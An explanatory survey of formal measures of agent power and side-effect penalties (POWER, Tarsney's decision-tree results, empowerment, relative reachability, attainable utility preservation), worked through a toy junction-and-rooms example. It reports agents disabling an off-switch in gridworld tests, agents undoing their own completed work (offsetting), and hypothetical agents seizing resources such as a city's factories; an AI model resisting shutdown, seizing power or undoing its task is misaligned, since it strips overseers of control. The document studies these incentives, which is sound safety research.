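An agent in the corridor reaches the junction whether or not it wants the options there. The two-phase story is a stronger claim, since it implies that the agent goes to the high-POWER state because of what it can do there. An appendix to the paper describes a small environment where most goals give the agent a reason not to go to the high-POWER state.

From its starting point, the agent can go north to a place where it can stay permanently or continue to a fork. It can also go north-east, straight to the fork, which leads to two dead ends. From the northern place, the agent can therefore settle there or in either dead end, but from the fork it can settle only in a dead end. For a fully patient agent with uniform i.i.d. rewards, POWER is 3/4 in the northern place and 2/3 at the fork. Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of goals, while going north-east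 is optimal for 2/3.

The reason is that an agent that wants one of the dead ends gets there a step sooner by going straight to the fork. With maintenance goals and γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 8.1 to it and the northern route 7.29. For an agent that wants the northern place, going north is worth 9 and going to the fork is worth nothing, because it can't get back. If the three goals are equally likely, the averages are 7.86 for north and 5.4 for north-east. An agent that doesn't yet know its goal should therefore go north, even though two of the three goals favour going straight to the fork. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a mean and a median. POWER, unlike the share of goals that favour an action, reflects how much is at stake for each goal.

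The 2020 version adds that no goal makes it uniquely best to go north and then on to the fork. Deleting the routes that no agent from this starting point has a reason to take lowers the northern place's POWER to 1/2 and leaves the fork's at 2/3, so the ranking by POWER then agrees with what most goals favour. Much of the northern place's POWER had come from options that an agent with a settled goal would never use.

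The detour arises because one branch leads into the other. Turner and colleagues prove that it cannot arise at a fork where two actions lead to entirely separate sets of final cycles and one set contains a copy of the other. At such a fork, the larger branch tends to have more POWER, and a patient agent tends to choose it. Here "tends" means that if the rewards of any reward function are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals will favour the larger branch as the smaller one. The paper suggests that such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

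### Agents that already know what they want

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks when agents with fixed goals would choose power, without using rewards or discounting. The agent moves through a finite decision tree and ends at a single outcome. It maximises expected utility and is certain that its utilities won't change. An outside observer knows only that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes, and neither favours any outcome in advance nor rules out any pattern of utilities. Power is the range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can bring about from its current position in the tree.

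The example of the babies also applies in this framework. Making a choice never widens the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, because any outcome still available afterwards was already available before. Only a chance event can widen that range. An agent that "pursues power" in a decision tree therefore either chooses the branch that shrinks its range least or gambles on a chance event.

In the simplest of Tarsney's definitions, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries plus others. He proves that an agent with unknown goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. The junction shows how weak this tendency can be. Suppose the agent can either go into R now or keep all three places available until later. With probability 2/3, R is not its favourite, so it keeps its options. With probability 1/3, R is its favourite, and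 it has no reason to prefer either choice because it will end up in R regardless. If it flips a coin in that case, it keeps its options 5/6 of the time. If discounting makes arriving sooner better, an agent that favours R goes there immediately, and the figure drops to 2/3.

The result is stronger under a stricter definition, in which the alternative to a free choice is a shaft that drops the agent into one of the three places with equal probability. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three places then strictly prefers the choice, because choosing lets it shift probability from a worse place to a better one. It will also take risks to get the choice. An agent that wants only R has a one-third chance of getting there by the shaft, so it would accept a risk of just under two-thirds of ending up somewhere it doesn't want if it otherwise got to choose.

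Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power may work this way, since they can improve an agent's chances whatever it wants. He makes a similar case for survival, because a living agent could usually produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. This is the best available support for phase one of the two-phase story, because an agent that knows its goal will gather power if the power makes success more likely. He concedes that the condition is very demanding, because most real choices close off some possibilities that the alternatives leave open.

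Counting options without regard to which outcomes they lead to is less reliable. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a fixed lottery over three outcomes, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more options, but an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. If the agent's goal is unknown, it is equally likely to go up or down.

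He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof compares two positions, each with the same three possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, which leaves the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes prefers the first position, where eliminating the bad outcome gives it a utility of 1, compared with 0.8 in the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second position, where raising the probability of that outcome gives it 0.6, compared with 0.5 in the first.

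POWER gives every state a single number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average best result is 0.625 for eliminating an outcome and 0.6 for raising one. If most agents were hard to please, raising an outcome would score higher.

Tarsney expects the incompleteness to matter least for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power or something close to it. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer a different position, and one whose prospects are otherwise poor may make large sacrifices and take large risks to gain it. He thinks the results may have little predictive value for agents in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous.

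## Empowerment before and after a task is finished

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. Unlike POWER, which requires choosing a distribution of goals, empowerment is defined without any goals.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, just as most would rather be rich than poor and free than in prison. Salge et al. suggest that these preferences all reflect a wish to be prepared. They also say that empowerment measures an agent's ability to change its future, whether or not the agent is using that ability, which makes it a measure of potential power.

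### From uncertainty to channel capacity

Empowerment comes from information theory, and its definition takes four steps:

- *Entropy*, H(X), is the uncertainty about an outcome X before anyone observes it. The formula is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, three equally likely outcomes have log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.
- *Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once someone knows Y.
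- *Mutual information*, I(X;Y), is the difference H(X) − H(X|Y), or how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X.
- *Channel capacity* is the most mutual information a sender can get through a noisy line by varying how often it sends each signal. The line itself stays fixed.

In empowerment, the agent's actions are the signals, the world is the line, and the agent's later sensor readings are what arrives. The *n*-step empowerment of a state s is:

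Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁ … aₙ) of I(A₁ … Aₙ ; Sₙ)

Here A₁ … Aₙ is a sequence of *n* actions starting from s, Sₙ is what the agent senses at the end, and p is the probability of each sequence. The number of steps, *n*, is called the horizon.

At the junction J, an agent that picks each of its three actions with probability 1/3 makes the outcome as uncertain as possible, at 1.585 bits. Knowing the action removes that uncertainty, so empowerment at J is 1.585 bits. In R, every action leaves the agent in R, so there is no uncertainty to remove and empowerment is 0. In a world without chance events, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of end states the agent can reach and tell apart. That number is three at J for every horizon and one in R.

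The agent must also be able to perceive the difference. If the two rooms looked identical to it from inside, its empowerment at J would be only 1 bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment.

### Why the definition takes a maximum

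Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so using it to score a state requires a policy, which the state alone does not specify. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) considers two natural choices. One treats all actions as equally likely, and the other uses the action probabilities that maximize mutual information.

Their example is an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state and one to a different state. If the agent chooses uniformly, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) This is nearly as low as if all 100 actions did the same thing, because the agent almost never picks the one that differs. The maximum is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is the correct value for a choice between two outcomes. The agent reaches it by giving half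 the probability to the unusual action and half to the other 99 combined.

Absorbing states make the problem worse over longer horizons. Jung and colleagues also analyze a world with three states and two actions, where the third state is absorbing. They report the effective number of options, which is 1 when the agent has no influence. In the second state, where each action has a different result, uniform choice gives 2 options at one step. At five steps the maximum is still 2, but uniform choice gives only 1.14 because most sequences end in the absorbing state.

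The same thing happens at J. Under uniform choice, the information falls from 1.585 bits at one step to 1.392 at two and 1.034 at five, because an agent that acts at random soon wanders into one of the rooms. But the maximum stays at 1.585 bits, because the agent can still end up in any of the three places.

The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are therefore used only to score the state. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) warn that these probabilities differ from those with which an empowerment-driven agent acts, and write that "empowerment considers only the *potential* information flow".

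### An agent that stays at the door

An empowerment-driven agent takes whichever action leads to the state with the highest expected empowerment. At J, staying leads to a state with 1.585 bits of empowerment and entering either room leads to one with 0, so the agent stays at J forever. It does this even when R is the room it wants, because the calculation doesn't include what the agent wants. The 2013 chapter by Salge and colleagues equates zero empowerment with the agent's death, which would include the case of an agent safely shut in the room it wanted.

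This damages the original proposal less than it sounds. The behavioural hypothesis in that chapter is that evolved organisms act as if maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty because the ball could go either way. The middle is a good position to prepare in, but the keeper has to leave it once the ball is on its way.

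Experiments in which empowerment produces useful behaviour often use tasks with a maintenance goal whose target state happens to have many options, so the agent succeeds by staying there. For example, Jung and colleagues describe control problems, such as balancing a pole, in which the aim is to keep a system going for as long as possible and failure is a state with no options.

Their taxi example looks more like a task with an end. A taxi on a grid of 25 cells picks up a passenger at one of four locations and delivers them to another. The taxi has six actions, and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for all 500 states, and their plotted values range from 1.55 to 2.75 nats. Empowerment is generally higher in the centre than in the corners. It also rises near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is aboard,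 near the destination. These peaks match the subgoals of the delivery task, even though nobody specified a reward.

The match at the destination depends on the world resetting after a delivery. The reset puts the taxi back in the centre with a new passenger to collect, so finishing the task gives the taxi new options. If a delivery ended the taxi's activity for good, dropping the passenger off would still count as an option beforehand, but the state afterwards would have an empowerment of 0. An empowerment-driven taxi would then drive to the destination and keep the passenger in the car.

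### Adding a reward for the task

The obvious remedy is to combine empowerment with a reward for the task. Suppose the agent at the junction gets 1 for every step in R, plus *c* times the empowerment of its current state. Each step at J is then worth 1.585*c* and each step in R is worth 1, so the agent enters R at once if *c* is below 0.63 and never enters if *c* is above it. For the achievement goal, which is rewarded only on arrival, the threshold is 0.063 at a discount rate of 0.9.

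The right weight therefore depends on both the kind of goal and options unrelated to it. If five more rooms opened off the junction, empowerment there would be 3 bits, and even an agent with the maintenance goal would stay outside for any *c* above 1/3. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) use a weighted sum of this form to train an assistant in *AvE*, but the empowerment in it is that of the person being helped, who still decides when to walk to the goal.

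*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) reproduces a 2019 equation in which Felix Leibfried and colleagues use a different combination. At each step, the agent receives α times the task reward plus β times the mutual information between its action and the next state. The mutual information depends on the policy the agent actually follows, so the agent has to act unpredictably to earn it.

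This changes the agent's behaviour at the junction. With no task reward and a discount rate of 0.9, the best policy stays at J with a probability of about 0.8 on each step and enters each room with a probability of about 0.1. The agent soon locks itself into a room chosen at random, because staying at J generates no information if the agent is certain to stay.

With an added reward of 1 for each step in R, the agent almost always ends up in R if a nat of information is also worth 1. If a nat is worth 5, it ends up in L about 14% of the time. The bonus for information makes the agent leave a choice partly to chance when it could have made that choice reliably.

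### Why actual behaviour doesn't measure exercised power

Empowerment measures potential power by taking a maximum, so replacing the maximum with the agent's actual behaviour might seem to measure exercised power. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) make this replacement possible in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* by defining the empowerment of a single fixed agent. They take the distinction between potential and actual information flow from Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 dissertation.

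Actual information flow gives strange results at the junction:

| What the agent does at J | Chance that it is in R next | Information from action to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enters R for certain | 1 | 0 bits |
| Enters R with probability 0.9, otherwise stays or enters L with equal probability | 0.9 | 0.57 bits |
| Tosses a coin between L and R | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Picks one of the three at random | 0.33 | 1.585 bits |

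An agent that is certain to enter R determines where it ends up, yet it scores 0, the same as an agent that is already locked in and cannot affect the outcome. This is because mutual information measures how much someone would learn about the outcome by finding out which action the agent took, and there is nothing to learn if the action was never in doubt. The agent scores highest when it leaves the outcome to chance by choosing its action at random.

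The example with 100 actions shows the same thing. An agent that always takes the unusual action generates 0 nats, although any other action would have led to a different state. An agent that never takes it also generates 0. Choosing uniformly gives 0.05 nats and the best mixture gives 0.69, but neither figure describes an agent that knows which state it wants.

Dahl's subtraction handles this case better because it still gives 1 at J no matter how predictable the agent is. His formula compares what the agent did with something it could have done, whereas mutual information compares only actions the agent sometimes takes.

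Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Once the goal is fixed, an agent that pursues it deterministically sends no information from its actions to later states. They describe maximising this information as the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate. If an observer does not know the goal, the agent's actions can carry information again, but if the agent is deterministic, all of that information is about which goal it has.

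Lucas and Precup found the same contrast numerically in a world with two states and two actions. They searched through policies in steps of 0.01 for the one that sends the most information from actions to states. The policy they found gave the two actions equal probability in one state and probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 in the other. They also computed a policy for the opposite aim of *plasticity*, which is information flowing from an agent's observations to its actions. That policy was deterministic and ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of realised empowerment.

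### What a fixed horizon does near the end of a task

Near the end of a task, empowerment can depend on the choice of horizon. In the corridor of five forced steps, an agent cannot influence where it will be at the end of the horizon unless the horizon extends past the junction. With a three-step horizon, empowerment is 0 in the first three cells, 1.585 bits in the last two cells and at J, and 0 in R. With a six-step horizon, it is 1.585 bits throughout the corridor. POWER instead rises gradually along the corridor, because discounting gives distant choices less weight but does not exclude them.

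The horizon can also change whether the agent enters R. Suppose R contains two lamps, and an agent inside can set both in a single step. One-step empowerment in R is now 2 bits, for the four settings of the lamps, while at J it is still 1.585. An agent with a one-step horizon therefore locks itself in R, even if nobody cares about the lamps. With a two-step horizon, empowerment at J is 2.585 bits, because the agent can stay, enter L, or enter R and choose any of the four settings, so it stays outside again.

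A horizon can also be too long. With a ten-step horizon, the agent that chooses freely among three places on each turn until it dies has 1.585 bits of empowerment when ten turns remain. When nine remain, it has 0 bits even though it can still make nine free choices, because every sequence of ten actions now ends in death.

Turner and colleagues' first objection to empowerment, in an appendix to the POWER paper, is that its horizon *n* is arbitrary. They add that the measure ignores the agent's discount rate. They also describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether *n* is odd or even, so it does not converge as *n* grows.

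A simple world with this property has a hub and two rooms. An agent at the hub must enter one of the rooms, and an agent in a room must return to the hub. Empowerment at the hub is 1 bit for odd horizons and 0 for even ones, and the reverse is true in the rooms. If the agent starts at the hub and completes a task in one of the rooms, its empowerment falls by 1 bit with a three-step horizon and rises by 1 bit with a four-step horizon. POWER under i.i.d. uniform rewards falls slightly, from 0.588 to 0.579, at a discount rate of 0.9. For a fully patient agent, POWER is the same at the hub and in the rooms.

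Turner and colleagues also object to how empowerment treats choices made along the way. Suppose a journey has two possible stops followed by two possible destinations. In one version, each stop leads to its own destination, and in the other, the traveller can reach either destination from either stop. Empowerment at the start is 1 bit in both versions, whether measured over one step or two. But only the second version lets the traveller choose any combination of stop and destination. POWER is higher in the second version because it counts rewards collected along the way.

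They concede that empowerment could be adjusted for such cases, perhaps by measuring how much information actions provide about whole trajectories. They still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes because it is already expressed in terms of optimal value.

### Feedback and whole trajectories

More recent definitions include an adjustment of this kind. The original definition is *open-loop*, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In Capdepuy's *closed-loop* version, the agent can respond to what it observes along the way.

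The difference matters when chance affects what the agent's actions do. Suppose the agent's first step is a forced move to the junction, where a coin toss decides which way it faces. Its only actions there are to take the door on its left or the one on its right. An open-loop agent has to choose "left" or "right" before the toss, so it cannot influence which room it ends up in, and its two-step empowerment is 0. A closed-loop agent sees which way it is facing before it chooses, so it can choose the room, and its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

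Feedback creates a problem for ordinary mutual information, because actions and observations can share information when the observations are causing the actions. An agent that raises its hand whenever a light comes on has no control over the light. Abel and colleagues, like Capdepuy, therefore use *directed information*, which counts only what flows from actions to later observations:

I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁ … Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₁ … Sₜ₋₁)

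Each term in the sum measures how much information the actions so far provide about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations provided. Empowerment is the largest value this sum can take across all the ways the agent could respond to its history. Abel and colleagues also generalise the formula to relate actions in any period to observations in any other.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop form over the whole trajectory. In their deterministic examples, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. This measure handles both the traveller and the agent with a limited life. The two versions of the journey now score 1 bit and 2 bits, and an agent with nine turns left and three choices per turn scores 14.3 bits, even if the horizon extends past its death.

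At the junction J, an agent with *T* steps can stay throughout or enter either room on any step, which makes 2*T* + 1 trajectories. Empowerment at J is therefore 1.585 bits for one step, 3.46 for five and 4.39 for ten. The extra bits come from control over when the agent enters a room. In R there is still only one trajectory and empowerment is 0, so entering R loses more empowerment under the newer definition. That definition also still requires a horizon, and empowerment at J now grows with it.

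Both forms remain in use. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) both define single-agent empowerment with an open-loop sequence and a final state. The second paper also relates empowerment to the energy an agent uses.

The closed-loop form also applies to contests, where the environment is another agent. Abel and colleagues give the example of two poker players, Alice and Bob, who observe each other's bets. A player with more chips can make more different bets, and so has more empowerment. If Alice wins Bob's last chip, he leaves the game and she can no longer influence his bets, so her empowerment over the game drops to 0 at the moment she wins.

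## Reachability and attainable utility when a task is irreversible

POWER and empowerment measure what an agent could do from its current state. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers turned closely related quantities into penalties, so that an agent doing one task would not make other tasks harder to achieve.

A robot with the task of crossing a room may break a vase on the way because its reward function doesn't include vases. In an interview for the AI risk research podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind called this a *side effect*, an effect that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. Breaking the vase rules out every future in which the vase is intact, so a penalty for closing off options can discourage it even if nobody thought of vases in advance.

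A problem arises when the task itself closes off options. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the agent at the junction cannot enter R without losing access to J and L.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build a penalty from two parts. One is a *baseline*, which is the state the world would otherwise be in. The other is a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives:

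task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The weight β scales the penalty. Older methods measured deviation by whether the agent could still return to the baseline. That measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one.

*Relative reachability* looks at every state instead. Write reach(x, y) for γⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of steps from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. (If moves have uncertain results, reach is the best expected value of γⁿ.) The deviation is then:

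average over all states y of max(reach(baseline, y) − reach(current, y), 0)

Suppose the baseline is to do nothing, which at the junction means standing at J. With γ = 0.9, entering R has these effects:

| State to reach | From J | From R | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| R | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The deviation is (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. If the doors stayed open, it would be 0.06, so the lock accounts for nine tenths of the deviation.

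R adds nothing to the penalty, because an agent in R counts as fully able to reach it. POWER, however, subtracts the reward for the current state. If relative reachability also gave no credit for the current state, the total penalty would hardly change, at 0.6, but it would come from different losses. Leaving J would not count as a loss, while arriving in R would count as losing R, a loss of 0.9.

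Krakovna and her co-authors considered penalising a fall in empowerment, but an agent can destroy one option and create another without changing its empowerment. If the agent at the junction swapped access to L for access to a new room, it would still have 1.585 bits. Relative reachability compares states one by one, so it registers the loss of L, and it ignores the gain.

In one gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it cannot be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, which leaves it movable. Neither route allows a return to the starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The older penalty, which depends only on whether the starting state can still be reached, therefore gave the agent no reason to take the longer route, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. An agent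 with the relative reachability penalty pushed it sideways.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses a different problem. Designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it after watching the agent, but the correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something needed to achieve the right goal. The paper's method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalizes the agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which the designers can generate at random.

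Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action *a* in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each auxiliary goal *i* has its own Q, and the penalty compares an action with waiting for one step:

- PENALTY(s, a) = sum over *i* of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|
- SCALE(s) = sum over *i* of Qᵢ(s, wait)
- New reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

Here R(s, a) is the task reward, and λ plays the same role as β.

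At the junction, take one maintenance goal for each location as the auxiliary set:

| Auxiliary goal | Enter R | Wait at J | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at J | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Be in L | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Be in R | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

Each Q is the reward for the current state plus γ times the optimal value of the next state. The current reward is the same whether the agent enters or waits, so it cancels when the two actions are compared. In the first row, both entries include the 1 that the agent collects at J. POWER needs an explicit subtraction to remove the current reward. The comparison still includes the reward on arrival.

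The changes add up to 18. Dividing by the scale, 26.2, gives 0.69.

The 0.9 in the last row is a penalty for getting closer to a goal. Turner and colleagues include it because an agent might resist shutdown, even though nobody minds if the agent gets better at something useful. When the designers are about to switch the agent off, it can do far better at almost any goal by disabling the switch than by waiting, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling it. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch gridworld, an agent penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, and so did one with relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues got the same result for decrease-only penalties with an inaction baseline, but they point out that penalizing increases also interferes with desirable changes.

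The off-switch level was one of five. The other four tested whether the agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, stop a pallet on its way to someone, or rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. Attainable utility preservation, with 30 random auxiliary goals, passed all five. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and conveyor-belt levels. An ordinary learning agent with no penalty failed the crate, person and off-switch levels.

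As few as five random goals were enough. Turner said in an AXRP interview that when he wrote the paper, he had no formal explanation for why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should protect things people care about. He began the work that led to POWER partly to find one.

### The price of finishing

The agent incurs these penalties even if it does exactly what the designers asked. If its task is to be in R, whether it enters depends on the penalty weight λ and on whether the task is a maintenance goal or an achievement goal. With attainable utility preservation, the maintenance goal is worth 9 at the moment of entering, so the agent enters if λ is below about 13. The achievement goal is worth only 0.9, so λ has to be below 1.3.

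The problem is worse when reaching the goal ends the episode, as it did in most of the gridworlds. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal afterward, so the penalty equals the whole scale. Turner and colleagues note that the agent then receives a reward of 1 − λ for reaching a goal worth 1, which is 0.33 at their default λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

Krakovna and her co-authors rely on the size of the task reward to handle such cases. The reward for an omelette should be large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the small amount of time saved by walking through the vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works because every way of making an omelette breaks eggs. The penalty for the eggs is therefore the same for every successful plan, so it affects whether the agent makes the omelette but not which plan it chooses.

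Suppose the junction is changed so that the agent can spend one step wedging R's door open before it goes in. With relative reachability, an achievement goal and a one-off penalty, the agent wedges the door and enters for any β between about 0.16 and 14. At lower values it enters without wedging the door, and at higher values it stays outside. If it has no wedge, it enters only if β is below 1.4. When β is 5, the agent therefore behaves ideally if it can avoid the lock, but doesn't do the task at all if it can't.

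So the designers need to know in advance how much irreversible change the task requires, or find out by trial. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That seems sensible, although the first useful behaviour may not be the least destructive one.

The difficulty persisted in larger worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward by creating or removing certain cells, and disturbing patterns of green cells counts as a side effect. With a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration, side effects fell to between 28% and about 75% of what an agent with no penalty caused, depending on the task. In one of the four tasks, the agent with the penalty earned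 11% more reward than the agent without one. But as the researchers raised λ, the agent eventually stopped moving.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a similar penalty to language-model agents and adjust its weight during use. Their safety guarantee depends on the agent taking a default action when the weight is high enough.

### Finishing the task and then undoing it

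Using the starting state as the baseline to address this problem would also penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. In a gridworld with a sushi conveyor belt, a dish moves towards a person who will eat it, which removes every option that involves the sushi. With this baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the dish off the belt on their way to an unrelated goal. Krakovna and her co-authors call this *interference*.

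The *inaction baseline* avoids interference by comparing the world with one where the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But this baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo its own work.

Suppose the doors at the junction stay open and the agent has the achievement goal of getting into R. After it enters and collects its reward, it incurs a penalty of 0.06β at every step it stays there, because J and L are slightly harder to reach from R than if it had stayed put. Walking back to J reduces the penalty to zero, and the agent keeps the reward. If the weight β is positive but below about 14, the agent finishes the task and then goes back. Above that, the penalty for entering outweighs the reward, so the agent never goes in. If the door is locked, the agent can't go back and incurs a penalty of 0.63β at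 every step from then on, which adds up over time to ten times the one-off penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour, which they call *offsetting*, in the conveyor-belt test with the vase. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and if it does nothing the vase breaks. With the inaction baseline and discounted reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. Relative reachability without discounting did not cause offsetting, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent had lost no options and had nothing to offset. When he interviewed Turner, the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, gave a more alarming example, in which an agent finds a cure for cancer and could then cause as many deaths as the cure prevented.

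To avoid offsetting, attainable utility preservation uses a *stepwise* inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step. The agent is penalized once, when it enters R. After that, doing nothing also means staying in R, so staying adds no penalty. Krakovna et al. adopted a variant of this baseline when they revised their paper, and relative reachability then passed the sushi, vase and box tests.

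The stepwise baseline has two problems. The first is that waiting isn't always harmless. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, and since the crash would ruin the coffee anyway, the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. The second is that the baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Both groups therefore use *inaction rollouts*, which predict what would follow if the agent did nothing for a while after the action, and compare this with what would follow if it had waited instead of acting.

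Rollouts help at the moment of the action but not afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Turner added in the interview that the agent would incur a further penalty for closing the door, because saving the vase changes its abilities relative to waiting. With the older inaction baseline, the agent would close the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never acted.

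The same incentive for an agent to undo its own actions is therefore good when it leads the agent to close the door, but disastrous when the agent has just cured cancer. A baseline defined only by what would have happened anyway can't distinguish these cases.

### Exempting what the task requires

The cure is the goal of the task, while the open door is only a means to it. Filan suggested to Turner that an agent might offset the effects of its instrumental actions but not the effects of achieving its final goal. Another suggestion was to let the agent offset what the wind does, but never what people do in response to the agent's actions. Turner thought both could work in practice but doubted that either was clean, and expected both to have edge cases that an agent could exploit.

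The locked room is one such edge case for the first suggestion. Losing J and L is a side effect of how the door works, neither a means to being in R nor part of what the agent wants. If the designers exempt only the achievement itself, the relative reachability penalty is still 0.63, because none of it was for being in R. The attainable utility preservation penalty falls by 0.9 to 17.1.

The penalty could exempt every loss that the task makes unavoidable. The agent would then be penalized only for destroying more options than the least destructive successful plan would. Entering R would incur no penalty if the door always locks, and a penalty of 0.57 if the agent could have wedged the door open but didn't. This exemption removes the unavoidable penalty for finishing the task without changing how the agent ranks its successful plans. But someone would first have to find the least destructive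 plan, and finding it was most of the penalty's purpose.

Another option is to give states different weights, so that losing L needn't count if nobody will ever want anything from it. Krakovna supports using human preferences to set the weights, and told AXRP that a useful, value-neutral measure of impact is probably impossible. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special to someone. The weights would need to reflect what people will want after the task, which is harder to learn than what they want now.

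Turner described an exemption that comes close to the distinction between potential and exercised power. The agent would be penalised for greatly increasing its ability to achieve its main goal, but not for achieving it. An agent that took control of a city's factories to make widgets would be penalised for taking the factories but not for making the widgets. The penalty for entering R would be very small, because the agent's value for its own maintenance goal rises only from 9 to 10. However, such a penalty ignores the loss of L completely, so it guards against the agent gathering too much power but does not protect the vase. By the time of the interview, Turner was inclined to think there was no clean way to do this by changing what an agent maximises.

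Krakovna and colleagues propose a simpler remedy for offsetting. They leave the penalty as it is and change the task reward, so that the agent receives it in every state where the task remains done. This turns an achievement goal into a maintenance goal. At the junction with open doors, an agent that uses the inaction baseline and earns 1 for every step in R will stay in R as long as β is below about 14. In the vase test, the agent would earn its reward as long as the vase was intact. Designers already have to say what the task is, so it seems reasonable to ask them which results should last. The remedy is less reliable for side benefits of the task that the designers did not think to include.

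Another option is to keep a reward that the agent receives only once, and restart the inaction baseline when the agent collects it. After the agent enters R, "doing nothing" would mean doing nothing from R onwards, so the agent would no longer benefit from going back to J. It would still have a reason to close the front door on its way to the store, but no reason to go home and close it after collecting its reward at the store.

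### A reward for being ready for the next task

The 2020 paper also changes what the penalty is based on. Its starting point is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards, in the same environment. The current task is the first of two. The second is unknown, and it begins in whatever state the first one ends in. While it works on the first task, the agent receives an extra reward for how well it could do on the second:

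extra reward in s = β × D(s) × sum over *i* of F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

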